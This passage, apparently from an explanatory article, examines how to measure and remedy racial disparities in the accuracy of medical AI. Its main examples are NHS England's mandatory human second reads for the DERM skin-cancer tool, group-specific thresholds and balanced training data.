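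If DERM assessed about 60 skin cancers in Black and Asian patients and missed none, that would be enough to show that its sensitivity in these patients is at least 95%. If 0.5% of skin cancers occur in these patients, a hospital trust that diagnoses 600 skin cancers a year would need 20 years to see 60. England had over 650,000 urgent referrals in 2023/24, which at the usual rate would include about 39,000 cancers, nearly 200 of them in Black and Asian patients. Researchers could therefore test DERM's sensitivity within three years by pooling national data, if DERM assessed enough of these cancers. Many may be ineligible, however, because Black and Asian patients more often have lesions on the palms and soles, which DERM can't assess.

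The rule is cheap for the NHS. Skin Analytics says it typically affects around 2–4% of patients. For a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals a year, that means 200 to 400 second reads, which would cost £3,400 to £6,800 at the company's price.

The patients bear a greater burden, because they lose equal access to quick discharge. If second readers send them on at the same rate as in Birmingham and West Suffolk, about two in five patients affected by the rule would face further review, while a white patient with the same AI result would be discharged.

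They may also get less protection than the rule suggests. Skin Analytics told NICE that healthcare professionals assess lesions less accurately in people from these groups, and that such patients more often end up on non-urgent waiting lists. If so, the human check is least accurate for the patients who must have it. The check is still worth having while DERM's accuracy is uncertain, because a second reader can only add referrals.

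### Comparing the remedies

Reporting results by group is the easiest remedy, and most others require it, but it works only if services record which group each patient belongs to. In the study by Oberije and colleagues, only one of three centres supplied ethnicity data, and that centre had none for 17% of examinations. NICE's experts also want studies to measure skin colour with a spectrophotometer, which is more accurate than the Fitzpatrick scale.

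Small groups also produce false findings of unfairness. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled patients' recorded race so that any differences were due to chance. A test that treated every image as a separate patient still found a significant difference in false-positive rates 52% of the time, compared with 5% for a test that kept each patient's images together. In 40 of the 117 models, pooling hospitals also produced apparent racial differences in AUC that disappeared within each hospital.

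Comparing standard patient categories can also miss the worst-served patients. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a search for groups of similar chest radiographs that didn't use recorded characteristics. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across these groups. Among the recorded groups, Black patients had the largest disparity, with sensitivity 13 points above average. Searching many groups will produce some extreme values by chance, but the differences in sensitivity were statistically significant in 7 of the 15 groups.

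To address the shortage of cancers, researchers can build a larger, targeted sample by collecting known cancers from many hospitals instead of waiting for them to appear at one. They can use this sample to measure the AI's sensitivity in the group but not its miss rate, because cancer is artificially common in the sample. A service can estimate the miss rate by putting that sensitivity into the formula above with its own prevalence and share cleared. The main drawbacks are that collecting the sample takes time and that cancers from elsewhere, photographed with other cameras, may not be representative.

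Balancing the training data is a less certain solution. When Lotfinia and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of radiographs from each racial group, the typical gap in false-positive rates was 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for models trained on the usual mix. Jones and colleagues had more success with a method that minimises the loss in the worst-served group. With this method, deferral improved accuracy at similar rates in every group. The method needs training data labelled by group, so it can protect only the groups that are labelled.

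Group-specific thresholds are quick to introduce and leave the AI unchanged. They suit groups whose scores are just higher or lower overall, which seems to be the main racial difference in the chest radiograph models. But they can't correct for an AI that ranks patients poorly within a group, and they require the service to know each patient's group. A threshold for a small group would also be unreliable, since it could depend on the AI's score for a single cancer, as it would in group B.

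Using race to decide who sees a doctor is also likely to be controversial, even when it helps the patients. Thresholds based on how the image was taken avoid this controversy. Lotter reduced a racial difference in missed findings by setting separate thresholds for different radiograph views. Separate thresholds for each mammography machine would work the same way, and the software can usually read the machine's model from the image file.

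A mandatory second read does not require a reliable threshold or a better AI, and it provides the evidence needed to decide when it can stop. Its disadvantages are delay, unnecessary referrals and dependence on readers who may have little experience with the group. Readers may also do worse when nearly every case they see is of one kind. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people classified pictures of galaxies that an AI had deferred. Those who saw mostly one type were less accurate on that type. If dermatologists react similarly, a list of almost entirely benign lesions would lead to more false alarms.

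A second read is therefore best as a temporary measure for a small group. NHS England's rule has a three-year limit, but it would be better to end the rule once a target number of cancers has been recorded, because three years with only a handful of cancers would leave DERM's accuracy in these patients almost as uncertain as it is now.
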